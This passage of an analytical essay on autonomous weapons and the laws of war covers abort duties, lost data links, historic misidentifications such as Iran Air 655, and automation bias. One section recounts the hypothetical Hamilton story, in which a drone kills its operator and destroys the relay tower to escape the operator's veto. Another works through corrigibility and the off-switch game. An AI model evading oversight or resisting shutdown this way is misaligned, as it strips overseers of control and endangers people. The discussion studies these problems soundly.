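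False alarms could easily overwhelm an operator. Suppose an aircraft passes 1,000 scenes in two hours, 10 of which are unusual, and its software catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the ordinary ones. The operator gets 107 referrals, of which 8 are real, and has just over a minute for each. After 50 false alarms, it would be natural to start approving referrals quickly. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked states to reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, but did not specify how.

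Someone also has to decide in advance what the aircraft does if an enemy jams the data link and nobody can answer its question. Attacking without an answer would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

### Limits set before launch

Another approach is to keep the aircraft away from situations it can't handle. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. It would also forbid using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

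A shorter mission leaves less time for things to change. Suppose the commander has checked that the track is empty, and groups of civilians arrive at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one group arrives within *t* hours of the check is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/2).

| Time since the last check | Chance that civilians have arrived |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
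| 12 hours | More than 99% |

Real arrivals are less random than the formula assumes. Lessons end at a fixed time and markets open on fixed days, so a well-informed commander could do better than the formula predicts by choosing the right ten minutes. A smaller area also helps because the commander can look at every building in it. Limiting the number of attacks stops the aircraft from repeating a mistake at five launchers before anyone notices, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely.

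Restricting the type of target is the most disputed of these limits. Under Article 52 of the treaty, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. The ICRC proposal would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its main attraction is that an object's nature is fairly stable and often visible, whereas a house becomes a military objective when soldiers set up a headquarters there and may stop being one when they leave. Software that only recognises shapes is better at identifying a launcher than at detecting a change in how people use a house.

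Military planners could object that the restriction excludes many lawful and important targets, such as a bridge that an armoured column is about to cross or a civilian lorry full of ammunition. An enemy could respond by moving its operations into ordinary vehicles and houses, much as the no-civilian rule would encourage crews to keep civilians nearby. The restriction applies only to autonomous weapons, so other forces could still attack these targets. This answers the objection when such forces are available, but less well for a country that bought autonomous aircraft because it expected to lose its data links.

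The proposal also does little for the people at the school. The launcher is military by nature, so the restriction would still let the aircraft consider it as a target. The restriction makes mistakes about the target less likely but doesn't address who is standing near it. The ICRC recognised this in its 2021 position and also called for limits on the situations in which armies use these weapons, for example only where no civilians are present. This is close to the no-civilian rule, except that people would apply it before launch, when they could check the school timetable as well as the camera.

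### What a pilot would see

It is fair to judge the software against its usual alternative, a pilot several kilometres up or an operator watching a screen, but not against a person standing in the school yard.

A person with good eyesight can distinguish details about one sixtieth of a degree apart. At a distance of 6 kilometres, that is about 1.7 metres, roughly a person's height, so the pilot could hardly see the civilians without a camera. Cameras magnify a narrow part of the scene. Trsek gives the widest view of the Predator drone's camera as 34° by 45°, compared with about 180° by 90° for human eyes. No ordinary camera shows people under a roof.

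The pilot probably sees what the software detected, a launcher, two people and a roof, but may understand more. Two small figures with bags, next to a building with a football pitch, at eleven on a Monday morning, suggest a school full of children. A pilot can infer this without a rule about schools and ask a controller to check before acting, while a program that only counts people cannot. Engineers could add a rule about schools, or use a model that describes pictures in words if tests showed that it could recognise a school from that height and angle.

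The pilot's advantage is largest in cases nobody foresaw, and it depends on having time to think. A tired pilot who has already heard that the building is a barracks may take the two people there for soldiers. Better technology can also change what the law requires before an attack, whether a person or a program makes it. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* points out that the meaning of "feasible" verification has evolved with new ways of gathering information. If the air force has a small drone that could look under the roof first, sending it may become part of the attacker's duty.

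## Whether a computer-controlled aircraft can abort an attack

A commander who takes every precaution before an attack can still be wrong about the target an hour later. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

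The protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, but it doesn't say who must cancel one. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies the duty to cancel mainly to the people carrying out the attack, who are usually the first to see that something has changed. If an aircraft carries out the attack by itself, there may be nobody to whom a change can become apparent. It makes sense, then, to require the commander either to keep someone watching or to have engineers build the check into the aircraft. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue that the duty never arises, which would reward a force for not looking. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly suggests monitoring as an extra precaution for weapons that do more by themselves.

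Under a similar rule in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, states outside the treaty must do everything feasible to cancel such an attack. Some of those states do not accept the ICRC's account of customary law. Türkiye, which never joined the protocol, told the Geneva experts that agreeing to their report did not mean accepting its wording as settled customary law, according to the UN transcript.

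Whether an aircraft can fulfil the duty to abort an attack depends on the reason for stopping. It may have to obey an order or respond to a stored condition, such as its camera detecting a person within 200 metres. Or it may have to stop for a reason nobody listed in advance, as a pilot might on realising that the people around a launcher are dismantling it.

### Weapons that can already break off

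For decades, some weapons have been able to abort an attack when a preset condition is met. According to published descriptions, Israel's Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to searching if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting. If it finds no radar before its fuel runs out, it destroys itself. The original Harpy has no data link through which an operator could call it off.

Harop, the successor to Harpy, has a camera and a two-way link. An operator picks the target on a video screen, and the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises that the operator can abort the dive and attack again later with the same weapon. In this case the newer weapon gives people more control over the attack.

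The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, also accepts orders in flight. Its controllers can redirect it by satellite link to one of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates, and it can circle while they decide. If a bus stops beside the original target, they can send the missile elsewhere. But a Tomahawk cannot land for reuse, so they need somewhere acceptable for it to come down.

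Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, originally used only a radar seeker. The launch crew set the area where it would search for targets, and the missile compared radar echoes with a stored profile. If nothing in the area matched, it destroyed itself. In 2008 Britain introduced a version that a person could also guide with a laser, because the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required closer human control.

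| Weapon | What can stop the attack after launch | What the weapon does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harpy | The radar stops transmitting | Searches again, and destroys itself when its fuel runs out |
| Harop | An operator aborts the dive | Circles, and can attack again |
| Tomahawk Block IV | A controller sends a new target | Flies to the new target |
| Brimstone, radar version | The seeker finds no match | Destroys itself |

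Obeying an abort order and stopping on a stored condition are both established functions, but these examples don't show that either would have helped the six civilians. The stored conditions in Harpy and Brimstone concern the target, so they would not stop an attack on a valid target next to a school. Manufacturers also rarely say in their descriptions how late an abort still works or how often it has failed.

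Even so, a weapon that can change course has an advantage over simpler ones such as a bullet, which nobody can call back. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) contrasts the predictable path of a bullet with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, which worries the ICRC.

### When the link is lost

An abort order is useful only if it reaches the aircraft. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on whether the aircraft needs permission to attack or can attack unless someone objects.

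Boeing's experimental X-45A needed a person's permission to attack. In a 2005 test, two of these aircraft worked out which was better placed to attack a simulated air-defence site, and a pilot on the ground then authorised the attack. If the link to such an aircraft fails before it receives permission, it doesn't attack, so jamming the link would protect the target. But a supervised aircraft that attacks unless an operator stops it loses its only human check when the link fails. Jamming could then prevent the operator from stopping an attack that would kill civilians.

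Engineers can program the aircraft to abort an attack when it loses contact with the ground station. The station sends a regular signal, and if the aircraft receives none for, say, ten seconds, it breaks off. This works even when no message can reach the aircraft, but it also lets an enemy stop every attack by jamming the signal.

Large remotely piloted aircraft such as the US Reaper normally follow a stored route when they lose contact with their crew. They may circle while the crew tries to reconnect, then fly towards a base. This can fail, as it did in September 2009, when the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan and a crewed fighter shot it down as it headed for the border.

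The Pentagon's 2023 directive bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting and engaging targets after communications fail, unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. The aircraft could still attack a launcher an operator had approved just before the link failed, but it could not look for another one. The operator would still have chosen the target, but could no longer change it if civilians arrived. The rule does not cover autonomous weapons.

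According to the UN, Türkiye also told the Geneva experts that it understood their text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had authorised. Navigation covers flying home after losing contact, but self-protection is more troubling if it includes firing at a radar that starts tracking the aircraft on the way back.

### The Geneva clause on deactivation

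Under the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, states should ensure that lethal autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

The "and/or" lets a state comply by fitting a self-destruct mechanism, even if nobody can stop the weapon during an attack. The original Harpy would arguably qualify because it destroys itself when its fuel runs out. The draft also didn't define "timely". An hour may be soon enough when an aircraft is still searching a desert, but it is too late for someone standing beside a launcher during the final dive.

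The wording could still change in the last week of talks. On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the parts of paragraph 36 that states should keep. Two days later, the chair presented a revised draft and told delegates that they would discuss paragraphs 34 to 37 together in an informal session that evening, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). After the adoption, the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Austria complained at a later meeting about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to the United Nations'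 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

None of these statements gives the adopted wording of the clause, which is in the non-binding final report that UNODA lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The December sentence is therefore evidence of what states were considering, not of what they agreed.

### Eight seconds before impact

How quickly a weapon must respond depends on how long it needs to change course. Suppose a civilian walks out from behind the launcher 8 seconds before impact, and diverting the weapon takes 4 seconds. The software needs 3 seconds to detect the person and classify what it has detected. Sending the picture to an operator and waiting for a reply takes another 4.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

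| | Software diverts by itself | Software asks a person first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time before impact when the civilian appears | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Detection and classification | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Sending the picture and waiting for a reply | None | 4.5 seconds |
| Time left | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Time needed to divert | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Result | Diverts with 1 second to spare | 3.5 seconds too late |

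With these figures, software that can abort an attack on its own can save a civilian who appears at least 7 seconds before impact. If a human must approve the abort, the civilian must appear at least 11.5 seconds before impact. A weapon travelling at 250 metres per second covers about 1.1 kilometres in the additional 4.5 seconds.

An operator already watching the video doesn't have to wait for the software to notice anything. But if receiving the picture, reacting and sending the order still take 4.5 seconds, only 3.5 seconds are left, half a second too few. A slightly faster link or a more agile weapon would change the result, so the example shows only that the last few seconds leave very little time for communication, not that people are always too slow.

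Software can also divert the weapon first and consult the operator afterwards. This works well with a weapon like Harop, which can circle and attack again if the operator decides that the figure was a soldier. A bomb can't make a second attempt, so diverting it ends the attack. It also has to land somewhere, so someone must find a safe place for it before release, which may be impossible in a crowded village.

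The software's speed helps only with what engineers built it to detect. If it detects people, it can respond to a civilian. If a soldier runs out with a white flag, software without a class for white flags may respond only to the soldier, or not respond at all if it treats soldiers as part of the target. A person might understand the flag at once but still be unable to act in time.

### The train at Grdelica

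On 12 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. An aircraft's crew launched a guided weapon from several miles away and steered it by watching the bridge on a screen. A five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge while the weapon was in flight. The weapon hit the train, and so did a second one the crew launched afterwards. At least ten people died.

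A committee set up by the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the attack in its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000). General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had said that the pilot saw a flash of movement with less than a second to go, too late to steer the weapon away. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who had analysed the footage, thought the crew had longer, but the committee noted that even by his estimate they probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds. Using the invented figures above, a person who was already watching would have needed 8.5 seconds.

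It therefore seems that faster software could have helped in the first strike, but only if it checked for the right thing. A program that looked for people standing near the bridge might not have detected passengers inside a carriage, and one that checked whether the weapon was still aimed at the bridge would have detected no problem. A rule to divert the weapon if anything large moved onto the bridge might have worked, provided the weapon could turn quickly enough.

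A lack of time doesn't explain the second strike. Clark said that the pilot realised he had hit the train, believed he still had to destroy the bridge, and came round again to aim at the other end. By then smoke covered the bridge and part of the train had slid towards the new aim point. The committee members disagreed about whether the crew had recklessly launched the second weapon. They agreed that the bridge was a legitimate military objective, that the crew had not deliberately targeted the train, and that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

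Amnesty International argued in 2000 that NATO should have stopped after the first hit, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the further civilian deaths it could expect. The crew had the information and authority to reconsider, but probably lacked a sense that the mission had changed. A simple stored rule, such as cancelling any further strike once the first has hit something unplanned, could have forced a pause. Arkin's proposed "ethical adaptor", which restricts a robot after unexpectedly harmful attacks, would do something similar, provided its software detected that the robot had hit a passenger train.

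The Grdelica attack is not clear evidence for either human or computer control. A person had too little time to save the train from the first weapon. That person had enough time before launching the second, but had the wrong priorities.

### Aborting for a reason nobody listed

The duty to cancel an attack applies even when no programmer foresaw the reason for cancelling, such as inspectors dismantling the targeted launcher under a truce. Stored conditions therefore can't guarantee that an aircraft will comply with the duty.

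Some soldiers go further and spare people whom the law allows them to kill. Michael Walzer, whose principle of "double intention" Arkin wanted his governor to follow, collected several examples in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, didn't shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that such a man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights, watched him light a cigarette, and found he no longer wanted to fire.

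Walzer didn't claim that these men had a duty to hold fire. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets even while they smoke or run to breakfast. An aircraft that applied the law and its orders perfectly would therefore have attacked both the soldier who was smoking and the one who was running, unless its orders excluded them.

In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that a soldier who may lawfully kill can still choose not to, perhaps out of pity or mercy. A machine programmed to attack whatever fits its target profile has no such choice. He objects that replacing the soldier with the machine removes something of moral value, even if the machine never breaks the law.

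This argument differs from the earlier objection that machines can't act for the right reasons. Leveringhaus only needs to show that a soldier who fires could have chosen not to, even if the soldier's motives are bad.

One reply is that cruise missiles and artillery shells can't choose to spare anyone either. Leveringhaus can answer that the person launching the missile could have refused to attack that particular target, whereas nobody faces the choice of sparing one particular crew if a commander orders an aircraft to attack any launcher in a valley. But a gunner who shells a position without seeing the soldiers in it doesn't face that choice either, so Leveringhaus's objection seems to apply to a good deal of ordinary artillery too. He could accept this and say that we have already lost something with such artillery, though many people would then wonder why autonomous weapons need special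 treatment.

Soldiers who are free not to kill are also free to kill unlawfully. Walzer's own examples include Robert Graves, who saw a German soldier taking a bath in the First World War and didn't want to shoot a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. Armies train and discipline soldiers partly to limit this freedom, because some would use it to shoot prisoners. Most of us would probably prefer a machine that spared every prisoner but no bathers to a group of soldiers who spared a few bathers but killed some prisoners. Leveringhaus might still say that the machine lacked something valuable, but it would be hard to justify the prisoners' deaths on that ground.

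Engineers could try to build mercy into the software with a rule against attacking anyone who is undressed. This rule would have saved the man in the bath, but not the one with the cigarette. It would also not be mercy in Leveringhaus's sense, because the machine would have no more choice about holding fire than about shooting.

A trained network might decline to attack in circumstances that no engineer had listed. But if the aircraft turns away from a valid launcher in an empty field, testers may be unable to find out whether it responded to something that mattered or to an irrelevant shadow. A pilot who turned away could explain the decision over the radio, and the commander could judge the explanation. Testers who can't get a reliable explanation from the network will reasonably treat the refusal as a fault and retrain the network to remove it.

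This suggests that the hard part of aborting an attack is distinguishing a justified abort from a malfunction. An aircraft that aborts for no stated reason is easy to build, but no air force would want one, and it would save civilians only by chance.

### When aborting counts as a loss

Training can also make an agent less likely to abort. Suppose engineers train an agent by reinforcement learning and give it 10 points for each launcher it destroys and nothing for anything else. A correct abort then scores the same as a miss. An agent that aborts whenever civilians appear will score lower than one that never aborts, so the training procedure will adjust the agent's weights towards attacking.

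The operator's veto also becomes an obstacle. If the operator forbids 30% of proposed attacks and the rest succeed, the agent averages 7 points per proposed attack, instead of the 10 it would average without the veto. Any action that removed the veto would therefore raise the average by 3 points, provided the agent could take that action and encountered it during training.

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about an AI-controlled drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. In the story, the drone had learned that destroying the sites earned points, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried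 the operator's orders.

Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that it was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The story is therefore not evidence of how military software behaves.

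The thought experiment illustrates a real problem with the scoring rule. The penalty for killing the operator blocked one way of escaping the veto, but the agent could still attack the tower that relayed the operator's signal. Engineers could penalise that too, but the agent might then gain points by flying behind a hill where the signal couldn't reach it. It could learn to do this without hating the operator or understanding what an operator is, as long as it had tried such manoeuvres in training and scored better afterwards.

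That condition excludes many systems. A recogniser that only labels pictures can't attack a tower. An agent that trains in a simulator without operators or towers has no chance to learn the trick. Engineers can also put the veto outside the learned part, in a separate circuit that the agent's commands can't affect. This is a good precaution, although it wouldn't stop the agent from flying behind the hill.

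Another option is to reward the agent for obeying an abort order, but the size of the reward matters. If the agent gets less for aborting than for destroying a launcher, it still has a reason to avoid the order. If it gets more, it has a reason to make the operator send one, for instance by aiming at a school. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues discussed this difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper about AI systems that accept correction. They found no fully satisfactory objective under which an agent would neither prevent nor provoke its own shutdown.

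### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a robot would have an incentive to let a person switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

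In a made-up version with the launcher, a good attack is worth 10 to the people the robot serves, an attack that kills civilians is worth −30, and switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks the attack has an 80% chance of being good.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a person who always judges correctly | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

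Waiting is best because the person stops the bad attacks and allows the good ones. If *U* is the unknown value of the attack and E is the average over the robot's beliefs, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting for a perfect judge, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. The left side is larger whenever the robot's estimates allow for both a good and a bad outcome from the attack. If they allow for only one, the two sides are equal and waiting adds no value.

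The robot therefore defers only if it is uncertain about what people want and the person is reliable enough for the answer to be useful. If the person in the example gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e*, or 8 − 14*e*. This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below about 43%, so the robot should defer even to a fairly unreliable operator.

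The more confident the robot is, the less reason it has to wait for the operator. If it is 99% sure that the attack is good, attacking at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so it should defer only to an operator who is wrong less than about 3% of the time. That is sensible if the 99% is accurate. But if the true figure is still 80% and the operator is wrong 10% of the time, the robot will attack at once, which is really worth 2, when waiting would have been worth 6.6. An overconfident recogniser, like the one the US Air Force tested, could therefore make a robot stop deferring to its operator.

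The drone in Hamilton's story fails the first condition. Its objective is to maximise points, and it has no uncertainty about that objective, so the operator's refusal gives it no information about whether the attack is a good idea. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, treats a refusal as evidence that it was wrong about what people want.

Such a robot would be hard to build. Engineers would have to give it a reasonable range of beliefs about what people value, including the possibility that a funeral or a truce matters. If that range leaves out what people actually value, the robot can become sure of the wrong thing and ignore instructions to stop. Ryan Carey showed this with examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), and argued for an off switch that works even when the robot's beliefs are mistaken.

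The basic game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting. This assumption fails in the last 8 seconds before impact, because the weapon will hit before the operator replies. The robot then has to choose between attacking and diverting. With its original 80% estimate it would attack, because the expected value of attacking is 2 and that of diverting is 0. It would divert only if detecting the civilian lowered its estimate below 75%, where the two choices have equal value. Whether the detection lowers it that far depends on how much weight engineers gave in advance to a figure beside a launcher.

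## What recorded misidentifications show about people and machines

In the off-switch game, whether a robot should defer to a person depends on how often each is wrong. Nobody has published good figures on these error rates in war, but official inquiries have examined some fatal mistakes closely. In the four cases below, American forces shot down civilian aircraft, allied aircraft or their own.

| | What the sensors reported | What the software declared | What people believed | Who could have stopped it |
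| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft sending a civilian code | No type; it displayed the data | A fighter was diving at the ship | The captain |
| Two Black Hawks, 1994 | Two slow contacts, with only a brief friendly reply | No type | They were Iraqi helicopters | The two pilots and the radar plane's crew |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A descending aircraft with no friendly reply | A missile that homes in on radars | The missile was coming for them | The battery's crew |
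| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track | A ballistic missile | A ballistic missile was coming | The battery's crew and their headquarters |

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts that the crew mistook the plane's signals for those of an F-14 fighter, and that the plane did not answer several radio challenges. Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

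The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its sensor data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry could compare the recording with what the crew remembered. The plane was climbing fairly slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. An operator also reported a military code associated with F-14s, but the recording didn't show the airliner sending it. He had probably picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

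Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the mistake after the attack, at first telling the public that the plane had been diving at over 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts this with Fogarty's findings that the plane was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles per hour.

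Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings in its title. The title is fair about Aegis's measurements, but the way the system displayed them probably contributed to the error. The large screens showed where the aircraft was, while its altitude appeared as a number on a smaller display. To see that it was climbing, an operator had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one during a gun battle. The Pentagon later decided to modify the displays and test operators psychologically, but disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In his covering memorandum to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the defense secretary told a commander to withdraw an administrative censure.

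An officer aboard the Vincennes called out that the contact might be a commercial flight. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote the following year that he had judged that the contact was not a threat. The two captains therefore reached opposite conclusions from similar data within a few minutes.

The case supports Arkin's claim that machines could sometimes do better than people under stress. A few lines of code could have compared successive altitudes and displayed "climbing". But this wouldn't have identified the aircraft as an airliner, because military aircraft can also climb and send civilian codes. A program would still have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that don't answer the radio.

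### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the pilots mistook the helicopters for Mi-24 "Hinds", Russian-made helicopters that Iraq flew, while an AWACS radar plane was controlling the fighters.

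The pilots had checked electronically whether the helicopters were friendly. One check failed because nobody had told the helicopter crews to switch from the code meant for use outside the area. A separate, encrypted check gave the lead pilot a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. The pilots then flew past to look. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds, and each pilot saw them only briefly from a fast jet. The lead pilot called out two Hinds. His wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, which the leader took as confirmation of the type.

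The AWACS crew could have prevented the attack. Some of them had spoken to the helicopters or seen their friendly signals earlier that morning, yet nobody warned the pilots. The Air Force's report concentrated on command and control problems, including what individuals didn't know, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

No software misclassified anything in this case. The final check was a person looking at the target, a safeguard many people would want before an attack. It failed partly because it wasn't independent of the earlier checks. Two electronic checks had produced no lasting friendly reply, so the pilots expected to see enemy helicopters. Checking twice with the same sensor has a similar problem, because the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistake.

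### The two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies radar tracks, recommends engagements, and can fire by itself if its operators choose that mode.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, so it gave no friendly reply. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for this class were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The battery's crew thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

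The crew had little to check the classification against. Their battery lacked its full communications equipment, so they had a poor view of the wider air traffic. Their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been a serious risk if the missile had been real.

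Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command found that the system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, describes the sequence of events in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When a missile track appeared, headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without an order to fire.

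If Scharre's account is right, the officer who gave the order made the attack possible without deciding to attack, and was probably thinking about readiness. People had chosen the mode, and the software acted as that mode specified. The incident doesn't fit the view that people decide and software only executes, or the idea that the machine acted alone.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust it. This made some sense for a system designed to stop heavy missile attacks. In 2003, however, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate could produce fatal mistakes. The same base-rate effect made most alarms false in the valley of lorries. The board recommended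 giving operators more control.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine hasn't reported it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which several hundred volunteers played the part of a drone operator. They saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned the volunteers that it could be wrong.

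When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer in roughly two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones, no better than chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand so they would take the task seriously, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

The volunteers weren't soldiers and had no experience of the robot's record, and following a good machine can be sensible. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the machine is right in

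0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1),

or about 79% of cases. For a machine that guesses, the figure is 30%. So the same habit of giving way helps in one case and does harm in the other, and an operator who doesn't know the machine's accuracy in current conditions can't tell which case it is.

Experience with AI also seems to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make some operators worse at checking the software's identifications.

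The experiment resembles what Israeli intelligence officers described to the journalist Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* in 2024. They said a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and a sample check had found it right about 90% of the time. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, that would be up to 3,700 people. They also said one officer had spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts check targets independently. The officers were anonymous, and no public inquiry has tested their account.

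### Drones that finish an attack, and drones that choose

There is good evidence that drones in Ukraine complete attacks on their own after a person chooses the target. The operator marks a vehicle on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it during the final approach, when jamming often cuts the link. Both sides use such systems, and Ukrainian companies sell them openly. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her estimate counts a hit on the marked object as a success even if the operator misidentified it.

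Evidence that drones have chosen their own targets is weaker, except for anti-radar weapons such as Harpy, which only have to recognise a transmission. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that one had selected and killed anybody that way. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked on their own on a small scale, though this was the manufacturer's own claim. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets. The agency had examined captured drones, so the claim is credible, but a drone's parts can't show whether it selected its own target in a particular attack.

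The July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is probably the best-documented public case, but even there reporters could say only that software appeared to choose the object the drone hit. Investigators would need the drone's log and the operator's orders to establish more, and armies have published neither.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The Bloomberg report *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published in The Straits Times, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media give higher figures.

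The Pentagon had apparently not published its findings by early December. KEYT reported that investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay on a need to look further into failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials meant to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The account below therefore relies mostly on officials who spoke anonymously.

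The school stood on land that had once belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, reports that satellite pictures showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and officials choosing targets used a seven-year-old picture.

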